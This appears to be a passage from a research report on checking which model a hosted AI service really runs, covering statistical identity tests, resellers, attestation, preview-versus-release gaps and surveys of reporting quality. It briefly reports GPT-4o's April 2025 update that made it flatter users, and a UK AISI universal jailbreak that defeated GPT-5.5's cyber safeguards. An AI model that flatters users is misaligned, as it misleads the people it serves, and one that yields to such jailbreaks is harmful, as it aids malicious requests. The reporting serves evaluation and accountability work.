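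Accuracy also depends on the task. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace suspect models to the models they came from, LLMmap ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases. Accuracy fell by more than half when Pasquini and colleagues simulated an application whose filter replaced refusals and any answer naming a model or company. A consumer app's ordinary filters might have a similar effect.

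### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A tester who has the advertised model's weights can run them and compare the answers with the provider's. Checking for identical answers doesn't work, even with randomness turned off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosts of two open models and never got exactly the same outputs as from their own copies, probably because the hardware and serving software differed.

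Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two samples of answers. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the trusted copy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the service. The null hypothesis is that the two are equal on the test's prompts:

$$H_0: P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

To measure how far apart the samples are, the test needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Writing $k$ for this count, $p$ and $p'$ for two answers from the trusted copy, and $q$ and $q'$ for two from the service, the distance is

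$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two samples of answers. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 6 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 6, and an answer from the copy and one from the service agree at 5. Before any scaling, the distance is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. If the service and the copy behave identically, the true distance is 0. The tester repeatedly draws both samples from the trusted copy to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

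The main simulations used 25 Wikipedia snippets as prompts, with about 10 continuations of each from each side of the comparison and at most 50 tokens per continuation. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against models with quantised (rounded) weights and models with watermarked (statistically marked) output. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected every swap to a different model except between close relatives in the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

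In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as faithful if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, and 11 of the 31 matched neither. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would explain fewer than one of these failures. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The researchers disclose that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and they report that no audited company saw the results before publication. The results are too old to show how these companies serve models now.

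A host that fails the test may still be running the right model with rounded weights, a watermark or a faulty sampling setting. The distance is also only a moderate guide to ability. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in how far apart two versions scored. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to an agent's choices of tools, which may be more relevant to tests of long tasks.

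### Ranking each answer

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, objected that a dishonest host could recognise repeated, unusual prompts and send them to the genuine model. Their test uses ordinary user questions and asks the service each one only once:

1. Send 100 prompts to the service, and generate 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted copy.
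2. Score every answer by how predictable its tokens are to the trusted copy. For each token, the score uses the logarithm of its rank among all possible next tokens.
3. For each prompt, find the position of the service's score among the 100 local scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
4. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the local ranking. If it runs a model whose wording is unlikely under the trusted copy, too many positions will be close to 1.

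Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's power across mixtures in which a quantised copy supplied from 0% to 100% of the answers. A perfect test would score close to 1 and a useless one about 0.05. Their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 on 4-bit copies of three small models. On 8-bit copies, it scored 0.13 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral.

In tests of live hosts, Model Equality Testing flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19%. Hugging Face's service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. Even a highly significant difference in outputs can therefore be unrelated to capability.

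Neither test can confirm which model wrote a particular answer. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, both check whether outputs fit a distribution, without using a sampling seed shared with the provider. A tester who got a remarkable proof from a host can show that the host usually behaves like the advertised model, but not that that model wrote the proof.

### Light quantisation and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues tested whether methods that use only the text of the answers can detect a host that saves money by serving an 8-bit copy of a model. For each of four models, they trained a classifier to distinguish the original from its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 answers from each. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance.

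Model Equality Testing also had low power, below 20%, to detect quantised copies of smaller models. Its power was higher for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models when the 8-bit copy answered every request, but fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, when that copy answered only 20% of requests.

These results are hard to reconcile with the median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, because both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens and a temperature of 1. Cai and colleagues don't explain the difference. Before relying on a pass, a tester should run the test on a copy of the model they have altered themselves, to learn how often it detects the alteration.

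For capability claims, light quantisation may not matter much. Cai and colleagues also ran benchmarks on the original models and on 8-bit copies:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, 8-bit | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, 8-bit | MATH, original | MATH, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 61.6% | 20.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 87.5% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
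| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9% | 71.9% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.2% | 82.0% | 86.8% | 86.9% | 37.4% | 37.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1% | 58.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 9.0% | 7.6% |

The two largest models lost less than one point on any of these benchmarks. The smaller ones lost more, up to 5.2 points for Llama 3 8B on MATH. That figure is doubtful because the paper reports no variation among four runs of the 8-bit copy, even though the sampling temperature should have produced some.

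### Looking for a small share of substituted answers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the most recent attempt to catch partial substitution and comes from a company, TokenRhythm Technologies. Honest hosts choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so the null hypothesis is that at least one of many legitimate configurations of the advertised model produced the answers. Such settings tend to shift all the answers together, while an occasional substitute adds a few answers that remain odd even after allowing for these settings.

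The tester collects one answer to each of, say, 200 prompts and runs the advertised model's weights over the text. Each token has a surprisal $s_t$, which is high if the model thought the token unlikely. The model also implies an expected surprisal $H_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$. At temperature $T$, the whole answer gets the score

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

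A typical answer scores near 0. The software chooses the single temperature that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to 0, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The tester sets the threshold for this count by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and using the one with the most answers above 3. In the four experimental settings, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

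With 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the other model, so the test works only if a large share of those 20 look odd. The test detected this substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. A model from another family was easy to detect. The hardest substitute to detect was the advertised model's predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. When the predecessor came from the developer's platform and wrote long answers with default settings, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers.

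The company couldn't inspect the hosts' servers, so it relied on their documentation and a short probe to class 26 endpoints as honest. The false-alarm rate on those endpoints stayed at or below 6.9%. One host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so a failed audit doesn't prove that a host substituted another model.

Mei and colleagues also report that the two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in their short-answer comparison when all the methods had to accept the same settings as legitimate. The company adapted the older tests itself, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

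Another method can estimate how many answers came from a substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random digits, coin flips and similar strings. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own habits. The method, called IRIS, needs no weights, but it does need an endpoint that the tester trusts to serve the advertised model. It counts answers that look unusual for that endpoint. If these make up a share $a$ of the trusted endpoint's answers, $q$ of the substitute's and $f$ of the suspect service's, the estimated share of substituted answers is

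$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

With $a$ = 2%, $q$ = 52% and $f$ = 17%, the estimate is 30%. If the substitute is unknown, $q$ is also unknown, and setting it to 100% gives a lower bound, here about 15%.

IRIS detected 30% substitution with an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but only on pairs of models that differed enough to qualify. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to quantisation and low-level differences in how the hosts run the model, so sensitive tests will often distinguish between hosts that all serve the model they advertise.

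Undetected substitutions have a limited effect on an average score if they are rare. If another model answers a random 10% of questions, the service's true score can differ from the advertised model's by at most 10 points, and usually by much less. But the tester could not rule out that the other model produced a particular success.

### Resellers

The effect on scores can be much larger at "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of the services between September and December 2025.

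On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a mathematics competition, a model that one reseller sold as the open-weight DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.9 points below the official service. Another reseller averaged only 2.6 points below the official services across the mathematics and science tests. Under one attack in the safety tests, official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 out of 1, compared with about 0.67 for the resellers' versions, so a safety researcher using a reseller would have underestimated the risk.

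Of the 24 endpoints tested with LLMmap, 11 (45.8%) failed because their closest match was a different model. LLMmap did well when Zhang and colleagues tried it on six endpoints of their own, with 3% false alarms and 5% misses. Model Equality Testing had 4.7% false alarms and 18.7% misses. But six endpoints are a small sample, and some of the identifications in the field look wrong.

The test matched two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.3% there, so GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have come so close to GPT-5. The resellers may have served GPT-5 with unusual settings, or some strong model missing from the library. The 45.8% is therefore better read as the share of endpoints that did not behave as advertised than as the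 share that secretly ran the named substitute.

A correct match can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, although its MedQA score had fallen by more than half. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or turned off its reasoning, which would leave its style intact. Price did not predict the drop in accuracy.

### Closed models and consumer apps

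The rank test and API-TAIL both need the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use them on GPT-6 or Claude. Model Equality Testing and IRIS can use a developer's own API as the trusted reference when checking a reseller. But if the developer's own API is in doubt, the only available reference is its earlier answers. A match then shows that the API behaves as it did before, but the tester still has to take the developer's word for which model that was.

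Consumer apps pose a further problem because they add their own system prompts. The host that failed up to 99% of API-TAIL audits had also added one, so a comparison between an app and an API would probably find a difference even if both ran the same weights. LLMmap suits apps better because it was trained on varied system prompts. A tester would first have to collect answers from each candidate through the API to build a current library, and would still get only the closest match.

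### Attestation

A provider can offer stronger evidence than any test of answers by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, producing a signed record called an *attestation*. A user checks the signature and compares the hash with the one expected for the advertised model. The user must then trust the hardware manufacturer rather than the provider's account of what it is running.

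Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. Total output fell by about 15% with one request at a time but by only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider operates. They didn't test a model spread over many chips, as the largest models are.

Attestation requires providers to have suitable hardware and give users the signed records. Someone must also be able to check what the hashes refer to, which Cai and colleagues say requires open-source serving software and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of the weights.

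A company with a closed model could publish a hash of the weights while keeping the weights secret. Testers could then confirm that they had all used the same file, so the model's name would consistently refer to the same weights. The hash would not show what is in the file, and a router or filter outside the protected environment could still change the answers.

### What a report can state

| Result | What the report can state | What remains open |
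|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint matches model X | Of the models in the library, X gave the most similar answers | Whether a model outside the library answered, and with what settings |
| An equality test finds a difference | The service's answers differed from those of the reference copy under the stated settings | Whether the cause was another model, quantisation, a system prompt or formatting |
| An equality test finds no difference | The test found no difference, and it catches a named alteration a stated share of the time | Smaller alterations, and whether X wrote any particular answer |
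| A substitution test finds nothing | The test found no sign of mixed models, and it catches a stated share of substitution by a named model a stated share of the time | Rarer substitution, or substitution by a close relative |
| An attestation passes | The hardware signed a record of software and weights with a stated hash | Everything outside the signed record |

Each statement also needs a date because it applies only to the period of the test. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few identity questions throughout the main experiment and saving the raw answers, so that someone with a better test can check them later.

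## Cases in which the tested version was not the version in use

With identity tests, evaluators infer a difference between models from their answers. In a few cases, the provider or the evaluator has disclosed that the tested version differed from the one in use, or has explained afterward what went wrong. The public version was often, but not always, the weaker one.

### OpenAI's o3 preview

OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The announcement came with results on two benchmarks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a score of 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize is the nonprofit that runs that benchmark. On FrontierMath, o3 scored "a shade over 25%" and other models less than 2%,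 according to Fortune (2025).

When o3 came out, OpenAI confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. Both benchmarks' owners then tested the released version.

| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% (low compute), 87.5% (high) | 41% (low reasoning), 53% (medium) |
| FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the released o3 and the preview. The released o3 was a different model, accepted images, could not use as much compute per question, and had been tuned by OpenAI for chat and products. It also had not been trained directly on ARC-AGI-1, whereas the preview's training had included 75% of the dataset.

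"Low" means different things in the two columns. Every compute tier of the released o3 was smaller than the version ARC Prize had benchmarked, according to a statement quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The drop from 76% to 41% therefore reflects both a change of model and a cut in computing, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

The released model's highest reasoning setting has no usable score. It answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That is about 30 correct answers, so the full score could have been anything from 30% to 93%. Earlier answers were more accurate than later ones, which suggests that the missing puzzles were harder. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. The medium setting is safer to compare, because it left only seven puzzles unanswered and would have scored 60% if it had solved them all.

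The FrontierMath gap is weaker evidence that the models differed. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, published its result for the released o3 on 18 April. Epoch AI had not run OpenAI's December test, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three other possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290).

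The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained nearly all of the smaller one, the preview would still have scored about 16% even if it had failed every added problem. The test settings could explain much more. OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, and the lower one was 10% or less, so the preview may have done about as well as the released model under ordinary settings.

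The December headline figure was too high as a claim about what the public would get, but it was a sound lower bound on what OpenAI could build, since a system had solved three-quarters of the puzzles within ARC Prize's $10,000 computing limit. That system had been trained on puzzles of the same kind, which matters if the claim is about reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Forecasters were right to take the preview seriously as evidence of where AI was heading, but a company deciding whether to buy o3 would have done better to wait until April.

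All these scores are now out of date. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the benchmark. Old FrontierMath percentages aren't comparable with new ones either, because Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the main set in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

Figures in a launch post can change within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of the Astra post. The draft sent to journalists had given 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% between snapshots taken at 2:23 p.m. and 5:17 p.m. on launch day, then rose to 83% the next day. OpenAI said adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. Anyone quoting such a post should record when they read it.

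### Llama 4 Maverick on a leaderboard

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, and on the usual scale the expected share of votes for model A against model B is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

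Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. Its launch text, reproduced by Willison, advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Many people noticed that the model on LMArena behaved very differently from the one available elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed to Meta's own wording as evidence that the two were different models.

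In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena confirmed that its leaderboard entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a version customised for human preference, and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers voted on, and added the downloadable model to the site. By 12 April, that model ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

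Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid testing customised models. That seems a weak defence of the listing. A year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the leaderboard, had published a policy that limited the public ranking to models with open weights, a public API or a public service. Meta hadn't released the experimental version, so it's hard to see how it qualified.

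The 1417 rating overstated the performance of the model people could download, and it measured voters' preferences. Voters may favour an answer because it is long or friendly, so the rating is much stronger evidence that Meta could build a chat model people liked than that it could build one that was better at mathematics.

A leaderboard score can also be too high because the provider chose the best of many. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the month before the Llama 4 release. They argue that a few favoured companies could test many variants and publish only the best score. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the claim of favouritism and says that any provider could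 submit as many variants as the site had capacity for.

Picking the best score biases the result upward, whoever is right about that. If 27 equally good variants each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, enough to make an evenly matched model appear to win 53% of the votes. That is probably much too small to explain a fall to 32nd place, so the customisation itself must have mattered more.

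Arena's rules are now stricter. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, allows an early listing only if the provider confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. Scores from before a release also stay marked as preliminary until there are enough new votes. Because the new votes played no part in choosing the model, they correct for the possibility that it was chosen because of a lucky score.

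Providers can still test several variants privately, and the identity check starts from the providers' own statements. The April policy also let a provider choose a system prompt for its public model on the site, so the right weights could have run with instructions that API users didn't have. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, no longer includes that permission.

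### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of an update that made GPT-4o too flattering but did not change the model's name. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" every day that week would have tested at least three configurations. During the rollout and the rollback, two people testing at the same time could have been using different ones.

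Before launch, OpenAI had tested the version it released. The standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

If an outside tester had accurately found in mid-April that GPT-4o was willing to disagree with its users, that finding would have been too favourable by 26 April, and a finding from 26 April would have been too harsh in May. OpenAI gave no sycophancy scores for either version, so readers can't tell from its account how large the error would have been.

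OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it had not announced it proactively. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, explain their known limitations, and include sycophancy in its launch tests. It did not promise to change a model's name whenever its behaviour changed, and its May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant kept the old name. An announcement still gives testers a date at which to split their results.

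### Serving faults at Anthropic

A model can also get worse when nobody meant to change it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in how the company served Claude in August and September 2025.

The largest was a routing error. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs and got worse answers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

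The other two faults affected how the servers picked tokens. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious syntax errors in code. The other, a bug in a compiler (software that translates programs for a chip), sometimes excluded the most likely token. In December 2024, Anthropic had found a related problem that occurred at a temperature of zero, the setting many testers choose to make results repeatable.

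An ordinary benchmark run could easily have missed this. Suppose a tester sent 200 separate questions during the worst hour, and misrouting cut accuracy on the affected ones from 70% to 50% (invented figures, since Anthropic published no accuracy scores). About 32 questions would have gone to the wrong servers, lowering the total score by about three points, less than the sampling error. At the initial August rate of 0.8%, the drop would have been less than a fifth of a point.

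Routing was "sticky", so once one message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. A tester who ran a single long programming session might have been on the wrong server for most of it or for none of it, so several short sessions would have been a better sample.

The faults also varied by host. At its peak, misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and neither token fault affected outside platforms. A paper that reports only "Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025" omits the host, which could have changed its result.

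Scores from July therefore overstated the model's performance for affected users in late August, and a test in late August might have understated its capability. Users' complaints led to the investigation. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company said it had since developed more sensitive tests, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

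Complaints began again in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to three changes in the Claude Code product, including one to reasoning effort. Each change affected different users at different times. The API and the weights were unaffected, so accurate API test results from April would have overstated the performance of the tool people were using.

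### Checkpoints tested before release

Outside evaluators often get a *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model from some point in its training. The first test of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, gave too low a result. Anthropic released this model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. UK AISI tested it in April 2026 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

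In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint under the same name. According to the institute's post, quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's partners had also received this checkpoint.

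With only ten attempts, chance would put the newer checkpoint at least this far ahead nearly one time in five even if the two were equally good. But the Cooling Tower result points the same way, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the April version that partners received as much stronger than an early internal checkpoint used in some published benchmarks. That helps explain why some people argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, which was true of the version in those tests. The early results remained valid lower bounds on what Anthropic could build, but they understated the capabilities of the version its partners had.

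METR was clearer about versions in its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, naming both the final checkpoint and the "railfree" one (presumably without the usual safeguards). A reader can therefore connect the test to the launched model, although the post doesn't specify which version its time-horizon figures are for. The test doesn't cover the newer version of Sol that ChatGPT subscribers got in August.

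Even when the tested version is well identified, publishing the results may require the developer's permission. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

Sometimes the evaluator runs out of time or access before the final version is ready. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of prompting that defeated its cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. The jailbreak is good evidence about the earlier safeguards, but it doesn't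 show whether the launched ones were any better. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complains that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

Developers' reports can also cover a version they didn't fully test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more parallel computing. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing could change the risk. The card also says the evaluations ran offline unless noted, so they didn't measure the live service.

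A model may have had no outside government test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### How common are such mismatches?

We can't tell from these cases how often the tested version differs from the version in use. They became known because the difference was large, because somebody tested the public version, or because the company chose to explain what had happened. If the released o3 had scored 72% on ARC-AGI-1 instead of 53%, far fewer people would have noticed. Anthropic appears twice for serving faults partly because it published detailed accounts of them, and a company that published nothing could have had more faults.

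Estimating how often such cases occur would require counting all the claims made about previews, checkpoints and hosted models, and retesting the versions that people later used. Nobody has done this for the wider population these cases come from, and it gets harder as providers withdraw old models. Monitoring fixed model names gives a rate of detected changes, but it doesn't cover previews that never had a public endpoint.

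## Surveys of how published studies identify their models

There is no count of such mismatches, but several teams have measured how often researchers state exactly what they tested, and have assessed how old or weak the tested models were. The largest of these surveys is *Frontier Lag*, which David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor first posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They gathered 112,303 records for January 2022 to April 2026 from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named language model and reported a numerical result. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, plus a large "other" group.

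Two people could not read that many papers, so a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the details from every title and abstract. It also processed the full text of the 4,766 papers, about a quarter of the total, that had a readable copy available.

### Named models with missing settings

In *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025) checked 159 papers from leading medical journals against a reporting checklist. According to Gringras and Salahshoor's summary, 96.9% of the papers stated the model version, but only 50.9% gave the date of the queries and 6.3% mentioned whether the model had web access.

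Survey results depend heavily on what counts as a version. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* reviewed 246 radiology studies and found that all of them named their model but only 27.6% gave the exact version. A paper that says only "GPT-4" would probably pass a loose check but fail a strict one. The strict check is more useful because the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 often answered the same prompts very differently.

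*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Eight papers identified the model only in general terms, such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and just 29 reported the temperature.

The table shows the share of papers that gave each detail. A dash means that the survey gives no comparable figure.

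| Survey | Papers | Version | Test date | Prompts | Search or tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | 159, leading medical journals | 96.9% | 50.9% | 49.1% (exact) | 6.3% |
| *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* | 246, radiology | 27.6% (exact) | 35.8% | 41.1% (in full) | – |
| Angermeir and colleagues | 85, software engineering | – | – | 59% (text or template) | – |
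| *Frontier Lag* | Full texts, all fields | – | 18.4% | 71.9% (strategy only) | 5.6% |

Ko and colleagues looked only at leading journals, which may explain why the papers they surveyed gave dates much more often than those in *Frontier Lag*. Reporting also differed by field. In *Frontier Lag*, 28% of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of coding papers.

Studies are especially likely to omit settings that arrived with newer models. Among 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%. The reasoning setting can change a score a lot, as GPT-5.4's drop on WinoGrande in the Stanford experiment showed. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) gave every setting that applied to their model. The share was higher in 2026, but still only 3.0%.

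Randomised trials, which medicine relies on most, may not be any better. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Among records that named a model, 67.8% gave a version, an access date, a sampling setting or something equivalent. For the 58 randomised trials, the share was 50%. Their software searched only titles and abstracts, and a trial may well give the version in its methods section, so their conclusion that nobody can attribute half of the randomised evidence to a definite version is too strong. The measure is also too lenient in one respect, because it counts records that give only a temperature setting, which doesn't identify a model.

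### How far behind the tested models were

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three ways a paper can fall short of the best AI of its day. Temporal lag means a newer and better model was already available. Tier lag means the researchers tested a weaker model although its developer had released a stronger one in the same family at about the same time. Third, the paper may omit configuration details, so readers cannot tell how well the researchers used the model.

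To measure distance from the frontier, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}_{\text{best public model on the test date}} - \text{ECI}_{\text{best model in the paper}}$$

Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the tested model and the frontier model was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. On Arena's scale, the median gap was 94 points, so the frontier model would win about 63% of the votes against the tested model. About one paper in six tested the frontier model.

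The index uses each model's best result on a benchmark across settings. A paper that tested the frontier model with reasoning off would therefore have a gap of zero, even if its results were far below what the model could do.

In a straight-line fit, the gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45), but the growth wasn't steady. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onward. The dip is probably due to GPT-4, which was the most common model in the 2024 papers and had been close to the frontier when many of those researchers ran their tests.

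The size of the median also depends heavily on two guesses. When a paper gives no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assume that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. When a paper says only "ChatGPT", they assume GPT-3.5 Turbo. They report what happens under other assumptions:

| Assumption or sample | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
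| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 usable papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means GPT-4o once that model was available | 9.01 |
| No papers that mention an unversioned "ChatGPT" | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best OpenAI model in the app at the time | 2.21 |

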